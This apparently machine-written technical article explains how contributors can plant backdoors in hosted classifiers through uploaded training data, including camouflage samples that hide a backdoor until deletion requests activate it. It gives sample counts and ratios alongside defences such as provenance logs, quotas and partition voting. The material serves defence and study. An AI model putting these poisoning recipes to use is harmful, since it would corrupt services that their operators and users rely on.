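# Backdoors planted through user-contributed training data, and the camouflage samples that hide them

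## Backdoors, hosted training and data deletion

A backdoor is a rule that a machine-learning model learns from tampered training data. When a certain pattern appears in the input, the model gives an answer chosen by the attacker; otherwise it behaves normally. An attacker can often plant a backdoor by contributing a small number of training examples, without access to the model or the computers that train it. Hosted services that collect data, train a model and answer queries for their users, known as machine learning as a service (MLaaS), are exposed to this attack when they train on uploads from people they do not know. Privacy law may also require these services to delete a user's data on request, and researchers have shown that an attacker can use such a request to activate a previously hidden backdoor.

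### A hosted image classifier

Consider a service that sorts photographs into ten classes, among them airplanes, frogs and ships. This is the task of CIFAR-10, a public collection of small images on which much of the research runs. Contributors, meaning the users or accounts whose data enter the training set, upload pictures with a label on each. The service pools the uploads and looks for the model weights $\theta$ that fit them best:

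$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i, \theta)$$

Each $z_i$ is one picture with its label, $n$ is the number of pictures, and $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the label. The sum weights every contributor's pictures equally. A picture with a wrong label affects training as much as one with a right label, and often more, because training typically responds most strongly to examples the model still does badly on, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry note in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019).

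Before release, the service measures accuracy on held-out test pictures and may also look for signs of tampering. Then it opens the model to queries. Some weeks later, a user asks the service to delete her pictures. Erasing the files is easy, but the model's weights still reflect them. Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos (2025) assume much the same sequence in *ReVeil*, their study of attacks on crowdsourced services. Their attacker is an ordinary user who uploads data, later files deletion requests, and needs no access to the model to prepare the attack.

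### The patch attack

Suppose one contributor takes pictures of frogs, ships and other things, pastes a small black-and-white checkerboard into the corner of each, and labels them all "airplane". The checkerboard is the trigger, the pattern that sets off the backdoor. "Airplane" is the target class, the answer the attacker wants. The doctored pictures are backdoor samples. Nothing in a picture of a frog supports the label "airplane", so these samples produce a large loss until the model learns a feature that predicts the label, and the checkerboard is the one feature they all share. After that, anyone who knows the trigger can paste it onto a new picture to make the model label it "airplane".

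Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced this attack in *BadNets* (2017), and researchers still use a visible patch with a changed label as the standard test for new defences. In a handwritten-digit recogniser, they used a single bright pixel as the trigger and tried all ninety ways of turning one digit into another. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of marked digits, and the error on unmarked digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. For American traffic signs, they used stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers, and their models classified 90% to 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. With a yellow square as the sticker, average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an untampered model.

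The attacker in that work was a dishonest training company, though, with full control over the training procedure, and in some of the digit experiments Gu and colleagues had to change the training settings to get the model to fit the poisoned data. A contributor has no such control, but this doesn't matter much. Alam and colleagues gave their attacker no influence over training, and a checkerboard patch still made models classify at least 99% of triggered pictures as the target class on each of four image collections.

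Triggers can take forms other than patches. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists patterns blended across a whole image, physical objects such as sunglasses, and sounds inserted into live speech. It also lists backdoors in text and malware classifiers.

### Measuring a backdoor on 1,000 test images

Two figures describe a backdoored model. Benign accuracy (BA) is its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. In the notation of Turner and colleagues, where $T$ adds the trigger to an input $x$ with true label $y$,

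$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

A model's BA and ASR can be measured with 1,000 test pictures, 100 from each class. BA is the share of all the unaltered pictures that the model classifies correctly, so 830 right answers give a BA of 83%. The ASR test leaves out the 100 airplanes, since "airplane" is the right answer for them with or without a trigger. ASR is the share of the other 900 that the model labels "airplane" once the checkerboard is added, so if it labels all 900 that way, ASR is 100%. *ReVeil* reports close to these figures for the patch on CIFAR-10, with a BA of 83.05% and an ASR of 100%.

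Leaving out the airplanes makes a noticeable difference when the ASR is low. If the mistakes of a model with no backdoor and 83% accuracy are spread evenly across the classes, it will label about 17 of the 900 pictures as airplanes, for an ASR of roughly 2%. Counting the real airplanes as well would raise that to 10%. Anyone comparing low ASR figures from different reports should check whether they include images from the target class.

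The operator of a service can measure BA at any time, but needs the trigger to measure ASR, and only the attacker has it. Gu and colleagues pointed out that validation on an ordinary test set cannot reveal the attack, because the set contains no triggered pictures.

### Relabelled and clean-label samples

The backdoor samples described so far are easy to spot, because a person who looks at them sees frogs labelled as airplanes. In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested how easily a service could find such pictures. They put 100 relabelled samples into a training set of 50,000, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted examples, and ranked the pictures by how poorly their labels matched that classifier's predictions. About 20 of the 100 were among the 300 worst matches, where chance would have put fewer than one.

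In a clean-label attack, every submitted example keeps its correct label, so this check does not detect it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) divides the literature into clean-label attacks and "dirty-label" attacks, the usual name for those that relabel examples. The crudest clean-label attack, pasting the checkerboard onto genuine airplanes only, mostly fails. The model can already recognise an airplane by its shape, so training does little to make it rely on the patch. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, Turner and colleagues got an ASR above 50% for only one class. Successful clean-label attacks alter the pictures slightly to make their true content harder to learn than the trigger, while a human reviewer would still agree with the label.

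According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more samples than attacks that change labels, but they assume less about what the attacker can do. In many services, the person who supplies an example does not choose its label. With malware classifiers, for example, attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or another outside process supplies the labels. A service that labels its own data therefore blocks the simple patch attack but remains open to clean-label attacks.

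### Removing a user's data from a trained model

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act both include a right to erasure. For a trained model, erasure takes the form of machine unlearning, which means changing the model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. Under the strict definition in *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019), unlearning succeeds if models trained on an example and then made to unlearn it have the same probability distribution as models trained without it.

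Exact unlearning meets this standard by retraining without the deleted data. The simplest version retrains the whole model from scratch, which is easy to explain and audit but takes a great deal of computation for a large model. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a version that needs less, called SISA (short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). The service splits its training data into non-overlapping shards, trains a separate model on each, and answers queries by majority vote. With 50,000 pictures in 20 shards, a deleted picture can have influenced only the model trained on its 2,500-picture shard, so only that model needs retraining. The service also feeds each shard to its model in slices and saves a copy of the weights before every new slice, so it can restart from the last copy saved before the model trained on the deleted picture.

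With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers, and it lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder collection with a thousand classes, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points, though starting from an already trained model recovered most of that loss. Sharding also stops saving time once the number of deleted examples reaches about three times the number of shards. A single contributor can easily exceed that limit. If one withdraws 200 pictures that the service had scattered at random over 20 shards, almost certainly every shard needs some retraining.

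Approximate unlearning skips the retraining and adjusts the existing weights to imitate its result. One common method relies on influence functions, which estimate how the weights would shift if a single example counted for slightly more or less in training. Deleting an example $z$ amounts to reducing its weight in the average loss by $1/n$, and the derivation in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) then gives

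$$\theta_{-z} \approx \theta^* + \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta^*)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell$ is the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest, so the step undoes some of the model's fit to that example. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it scales the step according to how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction. This single step replaces a whole training run. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (2023) describes a second family of methods, which calculate the gradients the deleted data contributed during training and add them back to the weights.

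It is uncertain how closely either method matches real retraining. The influence formula is a first-order approximation around the trained weights, so it is most reliable for small deletions. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) argues that the formal guarantees for such methods rely on impractical assumptions, including that the loss is convex, with a single valley. Deep neural networks have non-convex losses with many valleys. An operator who uses approximate unlearning gets an estimate of the retrained model and can't be sure how good it is without retraining.

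The choice of unlearning method also depends on what data the service still holds. In *UBA-Inf*, Huang, Mao and Zhong (2024) distinguish services that keep full access to the training set from those that lose it once training ends. Full retraining, SISA and some approximate methods that compute the Hessian need the original data. Some gradient methods can work from the deleted examples alone.

### Training once and training continually

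Huang and colleagues also distinguish between one-time and continual training, a choice that affects how long a backdoor lasts. In one-time training, the service collects data, trains a model and releases it. Users can add data only in that first round and can make a limited number of deletion requests later. In continual training, the service updates the existing model each time it has collected a set number of new examples, then releases the new version. Users can add and delete data throughout.

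Continual training tends to weaken a backdoor over time. Each update fits the weights to the newest data, and the model loses what it learned from older examples that no longer appear, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. If later batches contain no triggered pictures, the attack success rate (ASR) falls. A service that periodically retrains from scratch on everything it has collected does not benefit, because the backdoor samples are included each time. A contributor who can upload more backdoor samples in the next round can also counteract the forgetting.

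Huang and colleagues assume that operators of a one-time service have time to test the model at length before launch, but that a full set of defences would be too slow to run at every update of a continual service, so its operators would screen incoming requests instead. That seems plausible, but they offer no survey of what operators do.

### Camouflage samples

A camouflage sample is a correctly labelled training example, usually carrying the trigger or a variant of it, that an attacker adds to hide a backdoor. Some attackers use camouflage samples to keep the backdoor dormant until they have those samples deleted. Others use them to hide the backdoor samples from data filters while the backdoor stays active, as Qi, Xie and colleagues did in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022). *Decamouflage* (2020) is about an unrelated trick, also called camouflage,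 in which a picture shows something different after resizing.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Alam and colleagues, camouflage cut the patch's attack success rate from 100% to 17.7% and left accuracy on clean images unchanged at 83.04%. In a test set of 1,000 images, the model would still assign about 159 of the 900 triggered images to the attacker's target class. That rate is well above the roughly 2% that ordinary mistakes would produce, but an operator who does not know the trigger cannot measure it.

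The backdoor samples in that experiment carried false labels, so checking labels against pictures might still have found them. In a July 2026 preprint, *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, Zhao, Li and colleagues built a dormant backdoor that such a check would not find, because the backdoor and camouflage samples all keep their correct labels. The attacker also asks to delete only pictures he uploaded himself. The researchers tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and report that it worked with several unlearning methods.

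## Where user contributions enter training, and how much one contributor can change

A contributor can plant a backdoor only through a channel that feeds the training set, so an operator can start by listing those channels. They include upload pages and, less obviously, "not spam" buttons if the service uses the clicks as labels. For each channel, the operator needs to know who can submit data, who decides the label, how much another account costs, and whether a training example can still be traced to its sender. The answers below are typical, but services may differ.

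| Route | Who can submit | Who decides the label | Cost of another account | Tracing an example to its sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourced uploads | Any registered user | Usually the uploader, sometimes paid reviewers | Low, unless the service checks identity | Possible if the service stores the account with the file |
| Shared malware feeds | Anyone who uploads a file to a scanning platform | Antivirus engines | Outside the operator's control | Often only as far as the platform |
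| Correction buttons | Anyone who receives a result | The user, since the correction is the label | Low | Lost if the service keeps only totals |
| Continual updates | The same users, again and again | Same as for the original upload | Same as for the original upload | Needs a record of which data went into which model version |

A service that combines thousands of clicks into one label and then deletes the clicks can't find out later what else a dishonest account changed. To trace those changes, it has to record the account, the time, the source of the label and every model version trained on the example.

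Continual updates also increase the share of training data that one contributor can supply. Huang and colleagues simulated such a service with batches of new data 30% the size of the original training set, or 15,000 pictures for CIFAR-10. Someone who uploads 400 pictures supplies 0.8% of a 50,000-picture collection but 2.7% of such a batch, and the update fits the model to the batch. The difference widens as the collection grows, so a limit on anyone's share should apply to each batch as well as to the whole collection.

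### Labels that an outsider can steer

A service that assigns its own labels blocks the simple patch attack only if contributors cannot influence how their examples are labeled. In malware detection, they can. Developers of malware detectors often take their labels from VirusTotal, which runs each uploaded file through more than 70 commercial antivirus engines. They count a file as malicious once enough engines flag it. Many engines work by signature, searching each file for byte patterns from known malware.

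*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can cause training samples to be mislabelled without editing the labels directly. The attack adds a tiny file that antivirus engines already recognise as malicious to harmless Android apps, in a place the targeted malware detectors do not analyse. On average, about 20 engines then flagged each app. A detector trained on these apps therefore received the features of harmless apps with the label "malware".

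The experiments used 40,000 apps and three published methods of extracting features. When poisoned apps made up 1% of the training set, detection performance fell by 15% at settings that allow few false alarms. A more targeted version of the attack made the detector flag one chosen, unmodified app as malware while maintaining its overall performance. This took only 0.015% of the training data, or at most six apps, and anomaly detectors run on the training data did not catch it. Neither version is a backdoor, because neither creates a trigger that an attacker could add to other apps.

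A malware author who plants a backdoor would normally want it to make the classifier label malware as harmless, which doesn't require mislabeled training data. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer, Coull and Oprea, 2021) demonstrates this with an attacker who submits harmless programs to a shared feed, each carrying the same unusual combination of feature values. Antivirus engines correctly label the programs harmless, and a classifier that trains on them learns to treat the combination as a sign of harmless software. The attacker then builds the same combination into real malware. This clean-label attack worked on Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. The attacker needs no account with the company that trains the classifier, so that company's quotas and identity checks would not apply.

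### Poisoning of live services

The studies by Lan and Severi and their colleagues took place in the laboratory, but people have also fed bad data to live services. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US research organisation MITRE, includes one such case on VirusTotal. According to the copy of the record in AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers at McAfee found a set of ransomware samples that all had the same compile time. Someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn one file into many variants. Some of the variants could not run but were still labelled as the same ransomware family.

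Christiaan Beek of McAfee reported the case. Its original text, *added VirusTotal case-study*, says that several antivirus vendors began to classify the mutants as that family, although most of the mutants would not run. It concludes that the mutants poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to recognise the family. The vendors' labels are direct evidence that they accepted junk samples, but it is less clear how much any vendor's model changed as a result.

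Gmail's spam filter learns partly from its users' reports. Bursztein, who worked on defences against abuse at Google, described in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) how some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported large amounts of their own spam as "not spam" to move the filter's boundary in their favour. Google counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had shown that an attacker who controlled 1% of the SpamBayes filter's training messages could make it useless, and that a more focused attack could stop a victim from receiving particular emails.

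None of these incidents was a backdoor. The mutants on VirusTotal were themselves mislabeled, and the spammers wanted the filter to be more lenient towards their mail in general. Nobody described a trigger in either case that would switch the model's answer on demand. The incidents still show that outsiders push bad data through threat feeds and feedback buttons, sometimes on a large scale. The lack of a backdoor among them is weak evidence that nobody has tried to plant one, because a working backdoor leaves ordinary mail and files correctly classified, which gives an operator much less reason to investigate.

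Bursztein recommends two checks before a newly trained filter goes live: running it alongside the old filter on the same traffic to compare their outputs, and requiring it to correctly classify a "golden" set of known attacks and normal content. Both checks should catch a broad shift like the one the spammers wanted, but they would probably miss a backdoor because none of the test inputs contains the trigger.

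### Official guidance on training data

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It asks operators to log where each piece of data came from and what happened to it afterwards. The log should be append-only and cryptographically signed, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Whoever changes a piece of data should sign the new version, and the operator should check the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the operator should stop the run and audit the whole database.

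The agencies' shorter passage on new data and user feedback may matter more for a service that learns from its users. The agencies say that operators should hold both to the same security standards as the original training data, and repeat verification and validation whenever either enters the model. Corrections that users submit therefore need the same controls as data they upload.

Signatures and hashes show that a file has not changed since it arrived, so they cannot catch a backdoor sample that was already malicious when a dishonest contributor submitted it. The log becomes useful later, when the operator has found one bad example and wants to find everything else from the same account. It also needs some adaptation where users can have their data erased. The NSA accepts that operators may have to delete old material from an append-only database because it is no longer relevant, but does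 not examine erasure requests from individuals.

The document's advice on telling an attack from data drift is less useful for detecting backdoors. Data drift is slow change in real-world inputs that makes a model less accurate over time. The agencies suggest that gradual changes in performance usually point to drift and abrupt ones to an attacker. A backdoor typically causes neither, because the model's accuracy on benign inputs barely changes.

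Data collected from the web needs separate treatment because its contributors may have no account. Many public image collections are only lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on such a list can replace the pictures at that domain. The agencies estimate that controlling enough of a collection to poison it costs roughly $1,000 in many instances and as little as $60 in some. They also cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia by editing pages shortly before its scheduled snapshots. For lists of links, the agencies recommend that the curator publish a hash of each file and that downloaders discard any file whose hash doesn't match. NIST's guidance on attacks against machine learning recommends the same check.

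### Quotas and the price of accounts

An operator may also want to cap how much each contributor can add, because identifying contributors doesn't limit what they can do. Bursztein advises services to make sure that no small group of users or internet addresses supplies a large fraction of the training data. Services can limit how many examples each user contributes, or give each further example from the same user less weight.

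A backdoor does not need a large fraction of the training data. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes a dormant-backdoor attack called BAU that used 300 backdoor samples and 100 camouflage samples on CIFAR-10. Removing the camouflage raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.45% to 77.66%. Those 400 images make up 0.8% of the training set, so a rule that allowed each account to contribute 1% would have admitted the whole attack from one user. Huang and colleagues later used 600 backdoor and 200 camouflage samples in UBA-Inf, an attack based on the same principle, and reached an ASR of 100%.

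If an attack needs $m$ samples and each account may upload $q$, the attacker needs at least $\lceil m/q \rceil$ accounts ($m/q$ rounded up). With a quota of 20 pictures per account, the 400-sample attack needs at least 20 accounts and the 800-sample attack at least 40. The quota should count every file an account has ever uploaded, including deleted ones. Otherwise, an attacker who deletes his camouflage samples can upload that many more files.

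Reducing the weight of repeated contributions has the same weakness. Suppose an account's first example counts in full, its second counts half, its third a third, and so on. A thousand examples from one account then count as about 7.5 full-weight examples. If the thousand are spread over 50 accounts with 20 examples each, they count as about 180.

So the protection depends on what an account costs. Bursztein blames the widespread use of rate limits for much of the growth of black markets in accounts and internet addresses. Identity checks raise the price, but they also put off honest contributors and don't stop real people who act together. In 2017, for instance, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push down its ranking.

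Some attacks need so few samples that they fit under almost any quota. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that targets a single picture and its close variants. On CIFAR-10, it took 5 backdoor samples and 10 camouflage samples, and the attack success rate on those pictures rose from 0 to 100% after the camouflage samples were deleted. This attack is far more limited than a checkerboard trigger that works on every picture, but one picture may be enough for the attacker, for example if the service recognises faces.

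Limiting a contributor's share of the training data also works only if the training software is sound. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used a malicious add-on to the software to plant a backdoor from a single poisoned sample, with an attack success rate (ASR) above 97%.

### A guarantee from splitting the data

Quotas make an attack harder but don't guarantee that it will fail. Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) provides a stronger limit by splitting the training data, as SISA does for deletion, and having the separate models vote. Each sample is used to train only one model, so a prediction is guaranteed not to change if the attacker's samples reach too few models to overturn the vote, whatever those samples look like.

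The service divides its data into $k$ partitions. It assigns each example to a partition based only on that example, usually with a hash function, so adding or deleting one example never moves another. It then trains one sub-model on each partition, with the random choices in training fixed in advance. For an input $x$, let $n_c(x)$ be the number of sub-models that output $c$. The service returns the $c$ with the largest $n_c(x)$.

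Call the winning answer $A$ and any other answer $B$. Now suppose an attacker alters the contents of $r$ partitions. Only the sub-models trained on those partitions can change their votes. In the worst case all $r$ of them had voted for $A$ and now vote for $B$, so $A$ loses $r$ votes and $B$ gains $r$. $A$ still wins if

$$n_A(x) - r > n_B(x) + r, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad r < \frac{n_A(x) - n_B(x)}{2}.$$

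For example, suppose there are 250 partitions, and 150 sub-models classify a picture as a frog, 60 classify it as an airplane, and the other 40 votes are scattered. The gap is 90 votes, so $r$ must be below 45. If 44 altered partitions all switch their votes from frog to airplane, frog still wins by 106 to 104. If 45 switch, the vote ties at 105 each, and the result depends on the tie-breaking rule.

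Adding or deleting an example alters at most one partition. Editing one can alter two, because the edit may change the example's hash and move it to another partition. In this case, no attacker who adds up to 44 samples can change the answer, whatever triggers and labels he chooses, even if he knows exactly how the service works. Deletion requests don't let him alter more partitions if he deletes only his own samples, because the partitions that held those samples were already counted as altered. The same limit therefore applies whether a backdoor is dormant or active.

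The guarantee applies to one input at a time, and the operator can see the vote margin for every query. Suppose a user submits an image of a frog with a checkerboard in the corner, and the vote is 150 to 60 for "airplane". Then either a model trained without the attacker's data would also have classified the image as "airplane", or the attacker has reached at least 45 partitions. The operator can't tell from the vote count which is true, so he needs some other reason to believe that the attacker reached fewer than 45.

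That is a problem when the hash scatters one contributor's samples. BAU's 400 samples would fall into about 200 of the 250 partitions. Even a unanimous vote protects against only 124 corrupted partitions, so the guarantee doesn't cover this attack. The attack might still fail, since most of the affected sub-models would train on only one or two bad pictures among their 200 and may not learn the trigger from so few. But the operator would be relying on experiments rather than a proof.

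More partitions allow a larger margin in principle, but they leave each sub-model less training data. Zhang and colleagues saw accuracy on CIFAR-10 fall from 87.21% to 78.36% with only nine shards. With 250 partitions of 200 pictures each, accuracy would presumably fall much further. The predictions of weaker sub-models also differ more often, which narrows the margins. Bourtoule and colleagues found for SISA that starting every sub-model from the same pretrained weights can recover accuracy. This is safe only if contributors had no part in the pretraining data, because otherwise one contributor could influence every vote at once.

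### Keeping each account in one partition

The operator can get a much stronger guarantee from the same arithmetic by hashing the account instead of the example. All of a contributor's data then goes to one partition and can change only one vote, however many pictures he uploads. In the case above, the limit of 44 would apply to accounts instead of examples.

An attacker who wants to reach 45 of the 250 partitions now needs at least 45 accounts. If he can't choose where they land, he needs about 50 on average, because some will land in partitions he has already reached. If the service hashed individual examples instead, about 50 pictures from one account would be enough. The operator should keep the hash key secret. Otherwise the attacker can work out which partition each account name maps to and choose 45 names that all land in different ones.

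Account-level partitions also reduce the computation needed for deletion. When a contributor withdraws 200 pictures, the service retrains one sub-model instead of parts of nearly all of them, as in the earlier SISA example.

Keeping each contributor's pictures in one partition can make some partitions much larger than others, because a few contributors are very active. One person's pictures also tend to resemble each other, so each sub-model may learn from a narrower range of examples. A dishonest contributor can dominate their partition, especially if there is no quota, and so control its vote, which can decide the result when the other votes are close. The guarantee is based on the number of dishonest accounts rather than people, so the price of accounts still matters.

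### How many more samples an attack needs under sharding

In experiments on dormant backdoors, the service assigns samples at random to a few shards. These setups are too small to give a useful guarantee, but they test whether sharding makes an attack harder in practice, and the two main studies appear to disagree on this.

Zhang and colleagues say in their introduction that sharding can raise the number of samples an attack needs exponentially, but in their results section they write "almost linearly", which matches the numbers. The table gives the backdoor and camouflage samples for the patch attack on CIFAR-10 in both studies. The counts for the first study are as reported. I calculated those in the last column from the percentages that Huang and colleagues report for a 50,000-image training set.

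| Shards | Zhang and colleagues: backdoor / camouflage samples | Zhang and colleagues: accuracy on clean pictures | Huang and colleagues: backdoor / camouflage samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 / 100 | 87.21% | 600 / 200 |
| 3 | 700 / 300 | 83.20% | 600 / 300 |
| 5 | 1,000 / 600 | 81.29% | 1,000 / 500 |
| 7 | 1,200 / 700 | 79.83% | not tested |
| 9 | 1,500 / 1,000 | 78.36% | not tested |

In the first study, the number of backdoor samples rises by a factor of 3.3 from one shard to five, and reaches 1,500 at nine. That is five times the starting number for nine times as many shards. Exponential growth would have repeated the factor of 3.3 from five shards to nine and reached about 3,300.

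The total number of backdoor samples needed should grow at most roughly linearly with the number of shards. Random sharding divides the backdoor samples and the honest data in the same proportion. If a sub-model learned the trigger whenever backdoor samples made up a certain share of its data, sharding would not raise the total. If it needed a fixed number of them, the total would grow in proportion to the number of shards. Zhang and colleagues favour an explanation close to the second. In their CIFAR-10 results, the single model received 300 backdoor samples and each of the nine sub-models received about 167, whereas a fixed share would have meant 33 per sub-model.

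Huang and colleagues used 1.2% backdoor samples with one shard and with three, and 2.0% with five. They kept the patch attack's percentages the same for every shard count on handwritten digits, traffic signs and a reduced version of ImageNet. After deletion, its attack success rate stayed at or near 100% on the digits and traffic signs, and fell from 92.26% to 82.47% on the reduced ImageNet.

The two results differ less than they appear to. At five shards both studies used 1,000 backdoor samples on CIFAR-10, and they differ mostly in their starting point. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their sample counts to get a similar effect at each setting, while Huang and colleagues report the percentages they used without claiming that these were the smallest that would work. Their 600 samples may have been more than a single model needed, leaving some to spare at three shards. The studies also used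 different models and made camouflage samples differently, so the columns aren't exactly comparable. Together they suggest that with a handful of shards, the patch attack needs at most a few times as many samples, and sometimes no more than before.

Clean-label attacks seem to weaken more when training is split into shards. Huang and colleagues tested the attack of Turner and colleagues on handwritten digits, keeping the backdoor samples at 8% of the training set. Its ASR after deletion was 99.31% with one model, 73.50% with three shards and 54.03% with five. The ASR of a second clean-label attack, which uses a faint striped pattern, fell from 99.68% to 34.66%. An attacker could presumably recover some of this loss by adding more samples, but 8% is already a lot to upload.

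The sharding results also bear on the NSA's suggestion to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, planting a backdoor took about 167 samples when the model was trained on one ninth of the data and about 300 when it was trained on all of it. Nine times as much data therefore raised the number needed by a factor of 1.8. On handwritten digits, the number rose only from about 44 to 50. If that pattern holds more widely, a service can't count on its size for protection, and the number of samples an attacker can contribute matters more than the percentage of the collection they make up.

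## Camouflage samples that keep a backdoor dormant until they are deleted

In a dormant-backdoor attack, one contributor uploads both backdoor samples and camouflage samples. In the checkerboard example, the camouflage samples are images of frogs and ships that carry the checkerboard but keep their correct labels. They weaken the link between the checkerboard and "airplane" that the model learns from the backdoor samples. With enough camouflage samples, the released model labels most frogs with the checkerboard as frogs. The contributor then asks the service to delete the camouflage samples.

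### Why a correct deletion activates the backdoor

The service first trains on $D \cup P \cup C$, where $D$ is the honest contributors' data, $P$ is the backdoor samples and $C$ is the camouflage samples. After $C is deleted, the service must supply a model that behaves as if it had been trained on $D \cup P$. That is the training set of an ordinary patch attack, so carrying out the deletion as the law and the service's own specification require produces a model with a backdoor.

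The attack works better when the deletion is more faithful. Huang and colleagues tested their UBA-Inf attack with several unlearning methods on the same CIFAR-10 model, which had an attack success rate of 21.94% before the deletion. Full retraining raised the rate to 100%. PUMA, an approximate method based on influence functions, raised it to 80.44%, and GBU, which uses gradients, raised it to 83.60%. The approximate methods also lowered accuracy on clean images by three to four points, while retraining did not lower it.

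Alam and colleagues used heat maps to examine how camouflage samples suppress the backdoor inside a model. They trained one model with backdoor samples but no camouflage samples, and another with equal numbers of both. They then used GradCAM, a standard tool, to mark the parts of each picture that most affected the output. The marked area was on the checkerboard in the first model but spread over the rest of the picture in the second, although the checkerboard still had some influence.

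The camouflage samples also contain faint random noise, but their correct labels seem to account for most of the hiding. At the weakest noise level tested on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) before deletion was 20.55%, close to the 17.70% at the level that hid the backdoor best. Strong noise hid it less well, with an ASR of 33.61%, presumably because the model could then tell whether a picture with a checkerboard was noisy or clean and learn a separate rule for each case.

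### A rough estimate from the sample counts

An operator might want to know how much camouflage an attacker needs. Suppose there are $p$ backdoor samples and $c$ camouflage samples, and the model cannot tell the two groups apart. Let $m$ be the model's score for "airplane" minus its score for the true class on a picture with the trigger. Ignoring all other classes, the usual training loss on these pictures is

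$$L(m) = p\,\log(1+e^{-m}) + c\,\log(1+e^{m}).$$

The first term falls as $m$ grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest where $e^m = p/c$, and at that point the model gives "airplane" a probability of

$$\frac{e^m}{1+e^m} = \frac{p}{p+c}.$$

Using this probability to estimate the ASR assumes that a marked test picture tends to get the label of the marked training pictures it most resembles. The share labelled "airplane" should then be roughly $p/(p+c)$. A model that gave every marked picture the same probability would always output the likelier label, so its ASR would jump from 0 to 100% as $p$ passed $c$, but real models' probabilities vary from picture to picture.

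Alam and colleagues measured the attack success rate before deletion for four triggers, so their results can be used to test the estimate. The triggers were the patch; BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels; WaNet, which slightly warps the image; and FTrojan, which alters the image's frequency components.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, equal numbers (estimate 50%) | CIFAR-10, five camouflage samples per backdoor sample (estimate 17%) | Traffic signs, five per backdoor sample (estimate 17%) |
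|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 63.40% | 17.70% | 7.57% |
| BppAttack | 51.80% | 17.29% | 4.96% |
| WaNet | 53.31% | 18.70% | 8.89% |
| FTrojan | 51.97% | 17.90% | 5.09% |

The estimate does well on CIFAR-10. The number of backdoor samples ranged from about 500 for the patch to 5,000 for WaNet, but the four results at a five-to-one ratio differ by at most two points, so the ratio seems to matter much more than the number of samples.

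The agreement doesn't extend to the other image collections. On German traffic signs, the ASR was between a third and a half of the estimate. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the ASR was 18.68% for the patch and 1.40% for FTrojan at the same ratio. A model that always chose the more likely label would have an ASR near zero at five to one. Most of the results outside CIFAR-10 lie between that and 17%.

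### Why a few camouflage samples can be enough

UBA-Inf fits the estimate much less well. Its main CIFAR-10 experiment used 600 backdoor samples and 200 camouflage samples, according to two of the study's tables (a sentence in its text gives 400 backdoor samples). The estimate for three backdoor samples per camouflage sample is 75%, and the measured ASR was 21.94%. Huang and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of the two counts, including these:

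| Backdoor samples | Camouflage samples | Estimate | Measured ASR before deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 17% | 2.34% |
| 200 | 200 | 50% | 6.07% |
| 600 | 600 | 50% | 11.51% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 10.74% |
| 600 | 200 | 75% | 21.94% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 83% | 31.14% |

UBA-Inf's optimisation of its camouflage samples explains part of the difference, but probably less than half. For comparison, Huang and colleagues reimplemented BAU, Zhang and colleagues' earlier attack, under the name BAMU. BAMU does not optimise its camouflage samples this way, and with the same sample counts its ASR was 36.71%, still far below 75%.

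A likely reason is that the model can memorise exceptions. A large network can learn that the checkerboard generally doesn't matter and still fit a few hundred mislabelled pictures by their individual details. The derivation rules this out by assuming that the model treats both groups alike. The formula also leaves out the advantage that camouflage samples get from having labels that agree with everything else the model has learned about frogs and ships. This advantage should matter more in a model that recognises the pictures well. The models in the UBA-Inf experiments were about 93% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 83% in the ReVeil experiments.

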